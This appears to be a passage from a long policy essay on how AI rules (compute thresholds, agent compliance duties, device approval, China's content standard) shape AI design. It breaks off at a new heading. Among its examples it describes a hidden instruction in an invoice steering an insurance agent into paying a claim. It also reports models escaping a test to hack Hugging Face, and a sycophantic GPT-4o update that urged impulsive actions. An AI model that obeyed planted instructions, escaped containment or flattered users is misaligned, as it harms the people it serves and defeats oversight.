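Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs ten times as much.

The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model would pay about $14.2 million to train it on 17 trillion tokens and $12.5 million to train it on 15 trillion. If the EU's duties for systemic-risk models cost another $3 million (an invented figure), stopping at 15 trillion would save $4.7 million. Training on 12 percent less text would probably make the model only slightly worse, so the developer might well stop early.

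By contrast, a developer planning a run of 10²⁶ operations would almost certainly pay to comply. To get below the EU's threshold, it would have to cut its training compute by nine tenths, and the $3 million it saved on compliance would be about 2 percent of its computing bill.

A compute threshold therefore works much like the Japanese fuel-economy steps, in that it mostly affects products already near the line. It also mainly changes how long developers train a model and how large they make it. The developer who stops at 15 trillion tokens still builds the same architecture, with slightly less training.

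### Looking for models just below the line

Nobody seems to have documented AI models clustering just below a compute threshold, as Japanese cars did at each weight step. Such a cluster would be hard to detect, because researchers usually have to estimate training compute. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two either way, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, on either side of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Notifications to the Commission won't solve this, because developers below the threshold normally don't have to send one.

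Phi-3-mini's training compute is a quarter below the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but this is a coincidence, because Microsoft released the model more than a year before the Commission published the threshold.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models were therefore below California's threshold, but this does not show that Anthropic was avoiding it.

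But Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more capability from the same compute. The amounts of compute reported fit that explanation better than avoidance of the law. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as writing that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. A developer trying to avoid the law would aim just below the threshold, because using less compute than that would sacrifice capability for no legal benefit.

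Anthropic would also have gained little by keeping only some of its models below 10²⁶. A commenter on the same post pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest Claude models exceeding that threshold. If even one does, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. Keeping its other models below the threshold would exempt them only from transparency reports, and any above 10²⁵ would still fall under the EU's stricter duties.

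The law may still have had an influence. To find out, researchers would need to know each model's training compute and, ideally, the amount Anthropic originally planned to use.

### A limit that could change how developers train

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2026 Pachocki had suggested that developers voluntarily agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training.

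Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can introduce safety risks of its own. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, at 149 compared with 137. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic did not test every model in the same way.

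Kaplan's warning is a prediction about a limit that nobody has adopted, but it shows how much the choice of measure matters. The legal thresholds in California and the EU give developers less reason to shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because operations in both stages count towards the total.

### How many models the lines catch

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning forecast this number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025). They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the running total, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

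| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 reasonably well, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data from those years. For the end of 2024, which was not in that data, it gave 23 models above 10²⁵, compared with the 24 that the research group Epoch AI had counted. This is a better test, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of the largest 2024 training run as an input. By April 2025 the count had reached about 30 above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶.

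Counts for 2026 are harder to compare with the forecast because they depend on outsiders' estimates, and Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. The LessWrong commenter, for example, had put a group of Claude Opus models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and now thinks some of them used less than 10²⁶. The median forecast is only 24 models above 10²⁶ operations, so wrongly including six would inflate the count by a quarter of the forecast.

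Even a reliable count well below the forecast would not show that the rules had discouraged anyone. Kumar and Manning warned that regulation might make releasing models above a compute threshold less attractive, but did not include that effect in their forecast. They also did not predict how much compute developers would save through better algorithms, or exactly how developers would divide it between training and running models, and any of these three factors could cause a shortfall.

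Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model trained so far. A rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of that model's training compute would apply to about 15 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no steady increase. Developers would find it harder to aim just below such a threshold, because it would depend on what their rivals had trained. For the same reason, a developer might start a long training run without knowing which duties would apply at the end. Kumar and Manning's example partly addresses this by fixing the threshold for three months at a time.

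### A weakening proxy

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for capability, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), and they use capability as a rough guide to danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes AI researcher Sara Hooker's objection that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Algorithmic progress is the main reason the capabilities covered by a fixed compute threshold change over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of that range, and in less than seven months at the high end. A government that wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would have to keep lowering its threshold,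 which would subject more and more small developers to the rules.

Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pretraining compute as a good example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model now matter more than they did. California's definition counts reinforcement learning but not the compute used to run a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it reviewed based a duty on the latter. Developers can therefore make a system more capable by using more compute to run it, without crossing a threshold, and they have commercial reasons to do so whether or not a law counts that compute.

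Compute thresholds are usually defended on the grounds that they only have to be a good first filter. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler, two AI governance researchers, who argue that compute can identify models that deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capability and is easy to quantify. Developers can also calculate it before training begins, whereas they can't test for dangerous capabilities until they have a model. On this view, it does little harm to flag some safe models if the next stage places little burden on their developers. Missing a dangerous model is a worse failure, and algorithmic progress makes it more likely.

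*California SB 53* (2025), published by ETO AGORA, includes a finding by the state legislature that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Other critics think the thresholds are already too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones. He estimated that leading models are trained with around 10²⁷ operations. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that some frontier models had used less than a tenth of that. A threshold high enough to exempt every small developer could therefore miss some of the most capable models. A revenue test like California's can protect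 small companies without raising the threshold.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but worse on the third if outsiders' estimates are as unreliable as Kaplan says.

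The result could matter beyond California, because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). California may also come to rely less on the compute threshold. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

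In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted such standards without a compute threshold, developers would have less reason to keep training compute just below 10²⁶ operations. If it instead imposed independent testing and other strict duties only above 10²⁶, they would have more reason to do so than under today's reporting rules.

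## Do compliance duties keep language-model products on fixed workflows?

Compute thresholds concern the few companies that train the largest models. Far more companies build products on a language model someone else trained, and they must decide how much it does on its own. They can build a workflow, in which code fixes the steps and the model fills in some of them, or an agent, which chooses its own steps. In 2025, most of the products that researchers examined were close to workflows. Developers mainly cited reliability, but legal duties also mattered in a few cases.

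### One insurance claim, handled two ways

Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen and she claims $4,000 from her insurer. In a workflow, every claim goes through the same five steps. A language model reads the claim form and records the date, cause and amount. Ordinary code checks that the policy was in force on that date. The model matches the cause to a type of damage listed in the policy, and code calculates the payment. An employee then approves or rejects the payment.

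An agent gets a goal, such as settling the claim correctly, and five tools: the policy database, past claims, a list of repair prices, email and payments. It might notice an old stain in a photograph, find a similar claim from last year and email the customer to ask for the plumber's invoice. For the next claim it might do something different. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls this "solution autonomy", because a person sets the goal and the AI picks the means.

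| | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The same five entries for every claim | A different list of actions for each claim, plus the model's account of its reasons, which may be wrong |
| Test | Each step separately, on old claims with known answers | The whole task, because nobody knows the steps in advance |
| Human approval | One fixed point, just before payment | Before any risky action, whenever the agent reaches one |

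With five tools, there are nearly ten million possible sequences of ten actions, so the insurer can test only a tiny share of them. The workflow has only one sequence, though it isn't deterministic, because the model may read the same form differently on two occasions. When the model makes a mistake, the insurer knows which step to check. The workflow can also miss old stains, since none of its automated steps checks for them.

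A rule that required a person to approve every action would strongly favour the workflow. If the agent took 30 actions per claim, 1,000 claims would need 30,000 approvals, compared with 1,000 for the workflow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving every action as impossible for long chains of actions. It recommends approval at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. An insurer could follow that recommendation with an agent that always stops for approval before making a payment.

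### What organisations use

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. They collected the data from April to November 2025.

Of the 20 systems, 16 followed a sequence that people had set in advance. Only one explored freely, and it worked in an isolated environment where automated tests checked its changes to software. One of the 16 helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but the model decides how to carry out each step. The researchers call all 20 systems agents, as many companies would, so readers can't tell from that label whether people or the model choose the steps.

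The survey found a similar pattern. Among 60 deployed systems, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. The researchers recruited many respondents at events about agents and through their own networks, so the sample may not be typical.

Newer figures are less detailed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the software company Dynatrace, in which about half of large companies' agent projects were still pilots or proofs of concept and people checked 69 percent of agents' decisions. That percentage measures something different from the 68 percent in the earlier survey, because an agent can choose all its own steps and still submit the result for approval. The evidence that human checking has persisted into 2026 is therefore stronger than the evidence that fixed workflows have.

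Agents are still spreading quickly. The analyst firm Gartner forecast that up to 40 percent of business applications would include them by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. Models have also improved since Pan and colleagues finished their interviews, so the study's step counts may already be out of date.

### Why developers limit the steps

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the models' plans were unpredictable and long runs took too much time. Errors also add up. If one wrong step spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a ten-step task correctly 82 percent of the time and a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time. Having a person check the work every few steps keeps errors from accumulating.

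Of 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38 percent put technical performance first, which includes reliability, while 17 percent chose compliance and user trust and one person chose transparency and governance. But a developer who has avoided legal trouble by building a workflow might no longer rank compliance as a difficulty. Reliability can also be a legal concern, since a lender whose model gives the wrong reason for refusing a loan has broken the law.

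Security would give an insurer good reason to restrict a model even if no law required it. A dishonest claimant could hide a sentence in an invoice that tells the model to approve the claim. An agent that can read invoices and make payments might then pay the claim. In the workflow, the model has no access to payments, so the hidden sentence could at most make it enter false information. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything.

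Running costs explain little, because teams considered them negligible next to the pay of the experts whose time the agents saved.

Regulation did affect some other choices. Three of the 20 teams used open models, either to save money or because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data with an outside provider. In five cases, not including the insurance system, existing systems with their own security and compliance requirements limited what an agent could do or where the team could use it.

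### Two cases where rules mattered

The link to a particular law is clearer in a system that checks the identity of people applying for a US consumer credit product. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe deploying it as consultants. Previously, automated rules and human reviewers shared the work. The reviewers' notes did not always show why they had recommended rejecting someone, which was a risk because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires reasons for rejections.

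The new system runs four steps in a fixed order. It checks identity documents, fetches credit-bureau data, identifies which bank-transfer policies apply, and decides whether the applicant needs further checks. Each step produces a structured record for the next. About four in five cases now finish on the same day, compared with a median of two to three days before. The others go to human reviewers and take up to a week, so some of those applicants may wait longer than under the old system.

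A fixed order of steps was not enough to satisfy the law. The first version logged its actions, but auditors could not match the log entries to individual applicants, so the team had to change every tool to record the case number. An audit also found that the system had applied an outdated policy and required extra checks for customers who no longer needed them.

The law requires that the decision can be reconstructed. A fixed order of steps is a convenient way to meet that duty, but the law does not strictly require one. The general design that Guda and colleagues propose lets a model plan the steps, as long as it uses only permitted tools and every action goes into the case record. If the record is incomplete, a person takes over. The workflow in this case replaced simpler software and human reviewers, so it is not an example of a company giving up an agent for a workflow.

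The EU's AI Act may give lenders a stronger reason to prefer workflows. It requires oversight measures for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to match the system's autonomy. From December 2027, a lender that replaces a workflow with an agent may have to supervise the agent more closely, even if it makes the same decisions as the workflow.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports the second case, drawn from interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. One company under safety regulation had built an experimental team of agents that analysed possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drafted a table of requirements, but had not put it into regular use. Safety work required documented limits on the system's behaviour, which the developers could not provide because its output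 varied. This is much the same difficulty as in aviation, though the interviewees did not name a particular rule.

### Language-model projects that organisations dropped

A company worried about regulation might decide not to build a product. In Chappidi and Singh's practitioner survey, the only project with a reported legal concern was a language-model tool to help software engineers with infrastructure. The organisation dropped it while still defining the problem.

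Another organisation abandoned a chatbot for people applying for public assistance after it had reached deployment. The practitioner reported ethical, organisational and technical problems and a lack of resources, but not legal concerns, even though a mistake could have caused someone to lose a benefit. In three other cases, including an attempt to build an in-house language model, the organisation found it cheaper or easier to get the work done elsewhere, so it may still have used a system that someone else built.

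Chappidi and Singh cite earlier research showing that record-keeping requirements, including those in EU data protection law, can discourage practitioners from building systems that record personal data. This could affect agents more than workflows, because an agent that reads a customer's emails and past claims may need a long log to explain its decision, and that log will contain a lot of personal data.

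### Are regulated industries behind?

Pan and colleagues' data suggest that finance has not been slow to adopt agents. Of the 69 deployed systems they counted, 44 percent were for finance and banking, 48 percent for technology and 42 percent for corporate services. A system could belong to more than one category. Several of the researchers work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their contacts may have made finance look more prominent than it is. The count also doesn't measure how much freedom each system has.

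Software development is well ahead of other fields in using AI agents, according to an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Regulation may explain some of this, but software is also much easier to check. A coding agent can run tests and find many of its mistakes within minutes. The team behind the insurance system may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. That delay would limit the use of agents in insurance even without regulation, and it limits their use in unregulated work that is hard to check, such as planning an advertising campaign.

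A better test would compare regulated and unregulated companies that use AI for the same work. The interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues come close, because they all concern software development. Seven of the 12 companies used only AI assistants, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. The safety-regulated company with the experimental risk analysis was one of the four, so its regular use of AI was more advanced than that of most of the sample. The most advanced company had a single cloud platform and little old software to work around. Twelve companies are too few to settle the question, but regulation was clearly not the only difference between them.

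### China's tests of the model itself

Chinese rules for public generative AI services affect design in another way, because they set standards for the model as well as the product around it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the requirements in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. It is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jack Solutions explains that such standards become obligatory in practice when regulators cite them in enforcement measures.

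The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Some, such as bias and the disclosure of personal information, are familiar outside China, but ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes political censorship as the standard's bottom line. Providers look for forbidden content with a keyword library and classification models, which sort text into categories.

They also need banks of test questions. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions drawn from a bank of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. The standard requires the model to answer any question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to get illegal or "unhealthy" content, so a provider can't comply by making the model refuse everything.

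The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. Suppose a model gives 200 unacceptable answers to the 1,000 questions, and a filter blocks 180 of them. Users would see only 20, but the model would still fail because only 80 percent of its original answers were acceptable. A filter that works like the safety monitor on a robot arm is therefore not enough, and the provider has to change the model until it gives no more than 100 unacceptable answers.

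The 2024 document also requires providers to screen what users type in every conversation and to correct faults through further training. The national standard suggests using the test questions to improve the model and retesting it after each update, which makes frequent updates more expensive. Under the 2024 document, a company that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has been through the regulator's filing process. This gives a small company a reason to use an established Chinese model instead of an unfiled foreign one.

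These requirements are only indirect evidence of what providers do. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, so it may partly describe methods they already used. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, is unsure whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

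The standard also does little to keep products on fixed workflows. It adds fixed checks to a conversation but does not prescribe how the model should carry out a task. It covers services to the public, so it could apply to an insurer's customer chatbot but probably not to a claims agent that only employees use, even if that agent could make payments.

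## Are the designs that rules favour easier to control?

Credit rules give lenders a reason to choose models they can explain, aviation regulators want models that no longer change, and the FDA's approval route suits narrow uses. The evidence only partly supports the idea that these designs are also easier to control. Transparency helps engineers more reliably than it helps the people who use a model. Locked models can lose accuracy when conditions change, and a set of narrow tools can cause problems that tests of each tool would miss.

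### Do people notice a transparent model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw those amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

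The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. Those who saw the two-feature model's workings were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

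A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model's, and transparency no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the price, and seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Having people estimate first and warning them about unusual apartments are both remedies that don't require a transparent model.

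The participants were amateurs who earned a flat $1 to $2.50, so they had little reason to search for mistakes. The researchers made better use of transparency, since they could read the $350,000 figure and work out which apartments the model would get wrong. An engineer or inspector with time to study a model can do the same.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested models that first identify features people can name, such as a striped chest, then base their answer on them. The 705 participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. When the email model was wrong, people who saw the features it had identified still gave the right answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only its answer.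 The same comparison showed no significant difference in the bird task.

Some participants could also correct a feature and watch the model's answer change, but about a third never did. In the bird task, participants changed only about a third of the features the model had got wrong. Those who used the controls were right 86 percent of the time, against 79 percent for people who saw only the model's answer, though this may be because they were more motivated. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that even experts intervened less often as they became used to a model.

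The results of the two sets of experiments may differ because of what participants could check. A participant can look at a photograph and see whether the bird has a striped chest, but nothing in an apartment listing shows whether $350,000 per bathroom is reasonable.

It also helps to know that a model is flawed. In a pilot by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with a transparent model that the researchers had deliberately made worse. After a warning and some practice, their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model alone. No group used an opaque model, so the improvement may have come from the warning, the practice or common sense about cycling in high winds, rather than from the model's transparency. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared transparent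 and opaque models in a similar task. Errors were slightly smaller with the transparent model, but the difference was not significant.

Professionals can miss mistakes too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

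Correcting the model itself is the developer's job, and it is clearly easier with a simple model. An engineer could lower the apartment model's bathroom figure in a minute and calculate how every other price would change. Looking inside a complex model does not give an engineer the same control. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods that use a language model's internal activity to correct its errors, testing them on two models and 400 cases that physicians had judged. The errors were failures to recognise that a patient needed urgent care. The models represented the relevant information almost perfectly, yet the methods could not correct the errors.

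### What happens to a model that stays the same?

Locking a model lets investigators connect a failure to a particular version, but the model's performance can deteriorate as patients, equipment and records change, a problem researchers call drift.

The health service for US veterans uses a formula to estimate which patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. The formula is locked, and it is fairly transparent because it is a logistic regression. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied one version to the records of more than five million patients a year and treated the highest-scoring tenth as flagged. Of the patients flagged at the end of 2016, 18.3 percent went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3 percent at the end of 2020. The researchers estimated that the formula produced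 18,288 more false alarms in 2020 than in 2016. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

The formula still ranked patients almost as well as before. In both years it flagged about 48 percent of those who went into hospital or died. But these outcomes had become about a fifth less common, and the formula still flagged a tenth of all patients, so more of the flags were false. The health service could have reduced false alarms without changing the formula by flagging fewer people, but it would then have missed more patients at risk.

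Google's breast-screening AI had a similar problem in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers set the AI's threshold using data from 2016 and ran it in the background at two screening services in 2023. The AI would have recalled 11.3 percent of women for further checks at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. Its ability to distinguish scans with cancer from those without had held up.

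New equipment can have the same effect. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3 percent of those scanned on the same manufacturer's older model.

In both cases, a new cut-off would have fixed much of the problem. If a rule locks the cut-off along with the model, this simple repair has to wait for approval unless a change control plan already covers it.

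Other drift is harder to repair. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. All four became less accurate at estimating the size of patients' risks, and three also became noticeably worse at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients, so a ward that starts entering its observations later could make a model's predictions less accurate. The study excluded retrained systems, so it cannot show whether updated models would have done better.

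Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some deterioration in 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset, and recommends finding the cause before retraining. But a fixed model is an easy target for people trying to defeat it. A criminal who finds a type of payment that a locked fraud detector misses can keep using it until the next version arrives.

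Regulators may not hear about gradual drift because, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS*, it does not count as a reportable event in the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. They also tested software that looks for changes in patient data. It detected every switch to another hospital's patients in batches of at least 500, but was less reliable with smaller batches, so a small clinic could wait a long time for a warning. The software would also miss a change in how a symptom relates to a disease if the model's input data looked the same as before.

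### When an update does the damage

Companies that can update their models freely can fix faults quickly, but they can also introduce new ones quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was sycophantic, including by validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health, and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. It did not report how many people the behaviour harmed.

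The fault came from an update that OpenAI chose to release, so locking the model between releases would not have prevented it. The main difference from a medical device was that OpenAI could change the model for all its users without outside approval. A regulator's review might have caught the problem, but only if the reviewers had tested for excessive agreement.

The same freedom let OpenAI reverse the update within days. If a company needed approval to restore an old version as well as to release a new one, users could have the faulty model for longer. A regulator could avoid this by allowing an immediate return to any version it had already approved. That would help less with drift than with a bad update, because the old version may no longer suit the current patients or equipment.

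### What happens when narrow tools work together?

A narrow tool is easier to test than a general one, but a hospital may need many of them. Suppose it runs 11 tools on every CT scan, each looking for a different emergency, and each tool wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy scans. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that none of them flags a particular healthy scan is 0.95¹¹, or about 57 percent. In the other 43 percent of healthy cases, at least one tool raises a false alarm:

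1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

Like the two channels in Mobileye's cars, though, the tools may make some of their mistakes together. A patient who moves during the scan could confuse several tools at once, especially if they share an underlying model. The overlap makes a large difference to the result for 1,000 healthy scans:

| How the false alarms overlap | Scans with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| All 11 tools flag the same scans | 50 |
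| The tools make mistakes independently | 431 |
| No two tools flag the same scan | 550 |

Every row has 550 false alarms, and each tool has the same 5 percent error rate. A hospital that knows only how each tool performed in its own test therefore can't tell whether 5 percent or 55 percent of healthy patients will get a false alarm. To find out, someone has to run all the tools on the same scans, and perhaps nobody has done so if the hospital bought them from several companies.

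If the tools make mistakes independently, each could flag only about 0.47 percent of healthy scans to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Makers can usually get closer to that by raising the threshold for an alarm, but their tools will then miss more emergencies.

An error rate of 5 percent is not unusually high. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* reported 0.065 to 0.147 false alarms per examination for three chest X-ray tools, compared with 0.002 for human first readers.

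Testing tools separately also misses their combined effect on staff. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, radiologists described false alarms that led to second-guessing and extra communication. A good tool may lose much of its value when ten others send alerts to the same radiologist. If the alerts also move scans up the queue, and 43 percent of healthy scans get one, a place near the front is no longer a strong sign of urgency.

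A company that covers all 11 conditions in one product, as Aidoc does, can measure the combined rate directly. A count of possible uses would not show this advantage of broader products.

Narrow tools still have an important advantage, because they can't take actions nobody built into them. A rib-fracture detector can miss a fracture or report one that isn't there, but it can't email the patient or change a prescription. Together the 11 tools can produce at most 2,048 combinations of flags (2¹¹), and a person decides what to do about each. An agent that can send emails and make payments can do much more damage before anyone intervenes. The hospital can also switch off one faulty detector and keep the other ten.

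This limit depends much more on what the surrounding software can do with a model's output than on how broadly the developer trained the model. Aidoc's tool uses a foundation model but is about as limited as a set of single-purpose detectors. A narrow model that controls an insulin pump could kill someone even if it only ever performs that one task.

### Does a strict rule move people to a less regulated tool?

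A rule can make approved products easier to control, but people may still use unapproved ones. For example, a doctor whose hospital has no approved AI for a task can open a general chatbot on a phone.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from a survey of 357 physicians in December 2023 and January 2024. Some physicians described using unauthorised tools, mainly ChatGPT, through personal accounts and on their own devices. They sought second opinions on diagnoses, help with rare cases and help communicating with patients. Under EU law, software intended for diagnosis must be assessed as a medical device, and ChatGPT had not been.

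This shows that physicians used an unapproved alternative, but not that strict rules drove them to it. The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it cannot show how common the practice was. It also did not establish whether they would otherwise have turned to an approved tool, a textbook or a colleague. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, point out that physicians are adopting generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it, so slow hospital procedures may explain the use of unapproved tools as much as the law does.

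Better evidence would come from a place where a rule became stricter for one design but not for its substitute. If use shifted to the substitute there but not in a similar place where the rule stayed the same, displacement would be the likely explanation. Hospital network records could show some of this use, but not use on private phones. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for medical AI. The closest evidence from other fields comes from the French firms that patented more automation when hiring a fiftieth employee would have brought new duties.

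Displacement can cancel out a rule's benefits. Suppose doctors use an approved tool that makes a harmful mistake in 2 percent of cases. A stricter rule halves this to 1 percent but makes the tool slower to use, so doctors take some cases to a chatbot that makes harmful mistakes in 5 percent. If they move a quarter of their cases, the overall rate is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 percent, the same as before the rule. If they move more than a quarter, patients are worse off than before the rule.

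The result depends on how good the substitute is. If the chatbot made harmful mistakes in only 1.5 percent of cases, patients would be safer than before even if every doctor switched to it. This is possible, since Rader and Brownstein cite evidence that language models optimised for diagnosis have outperformed clinicians on complex case reports.

Even an accurate chatbot is hard for a hospital to control if doctors use it privately. The hospital doesn't know which version they used, has no record of its advice and can't withdraw the chatbot from use. A doctor who asked ChatGPT for a second opinion in the last week of April 2025 could have reached a version that agreed too readily with users, and the hospital would have had no way of finding out.

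## Should rules favour some architectures on purpose?

The rules for cars, medical devices and hiring tools mostly steered design by accident. Some researchers want legislators to steer it deliberately, by making the most autonomous AI systems illegal or expensive so that developers build tools instead. Others want rules that favour no design, a different trigger for the rules, or a better test. The case for deliberate steering is stronger for limits on what a finished system can do on its own than for rules about how developers build the model inside it, because simple software can turn a passive model into an agent.

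### Banning the most capable planners

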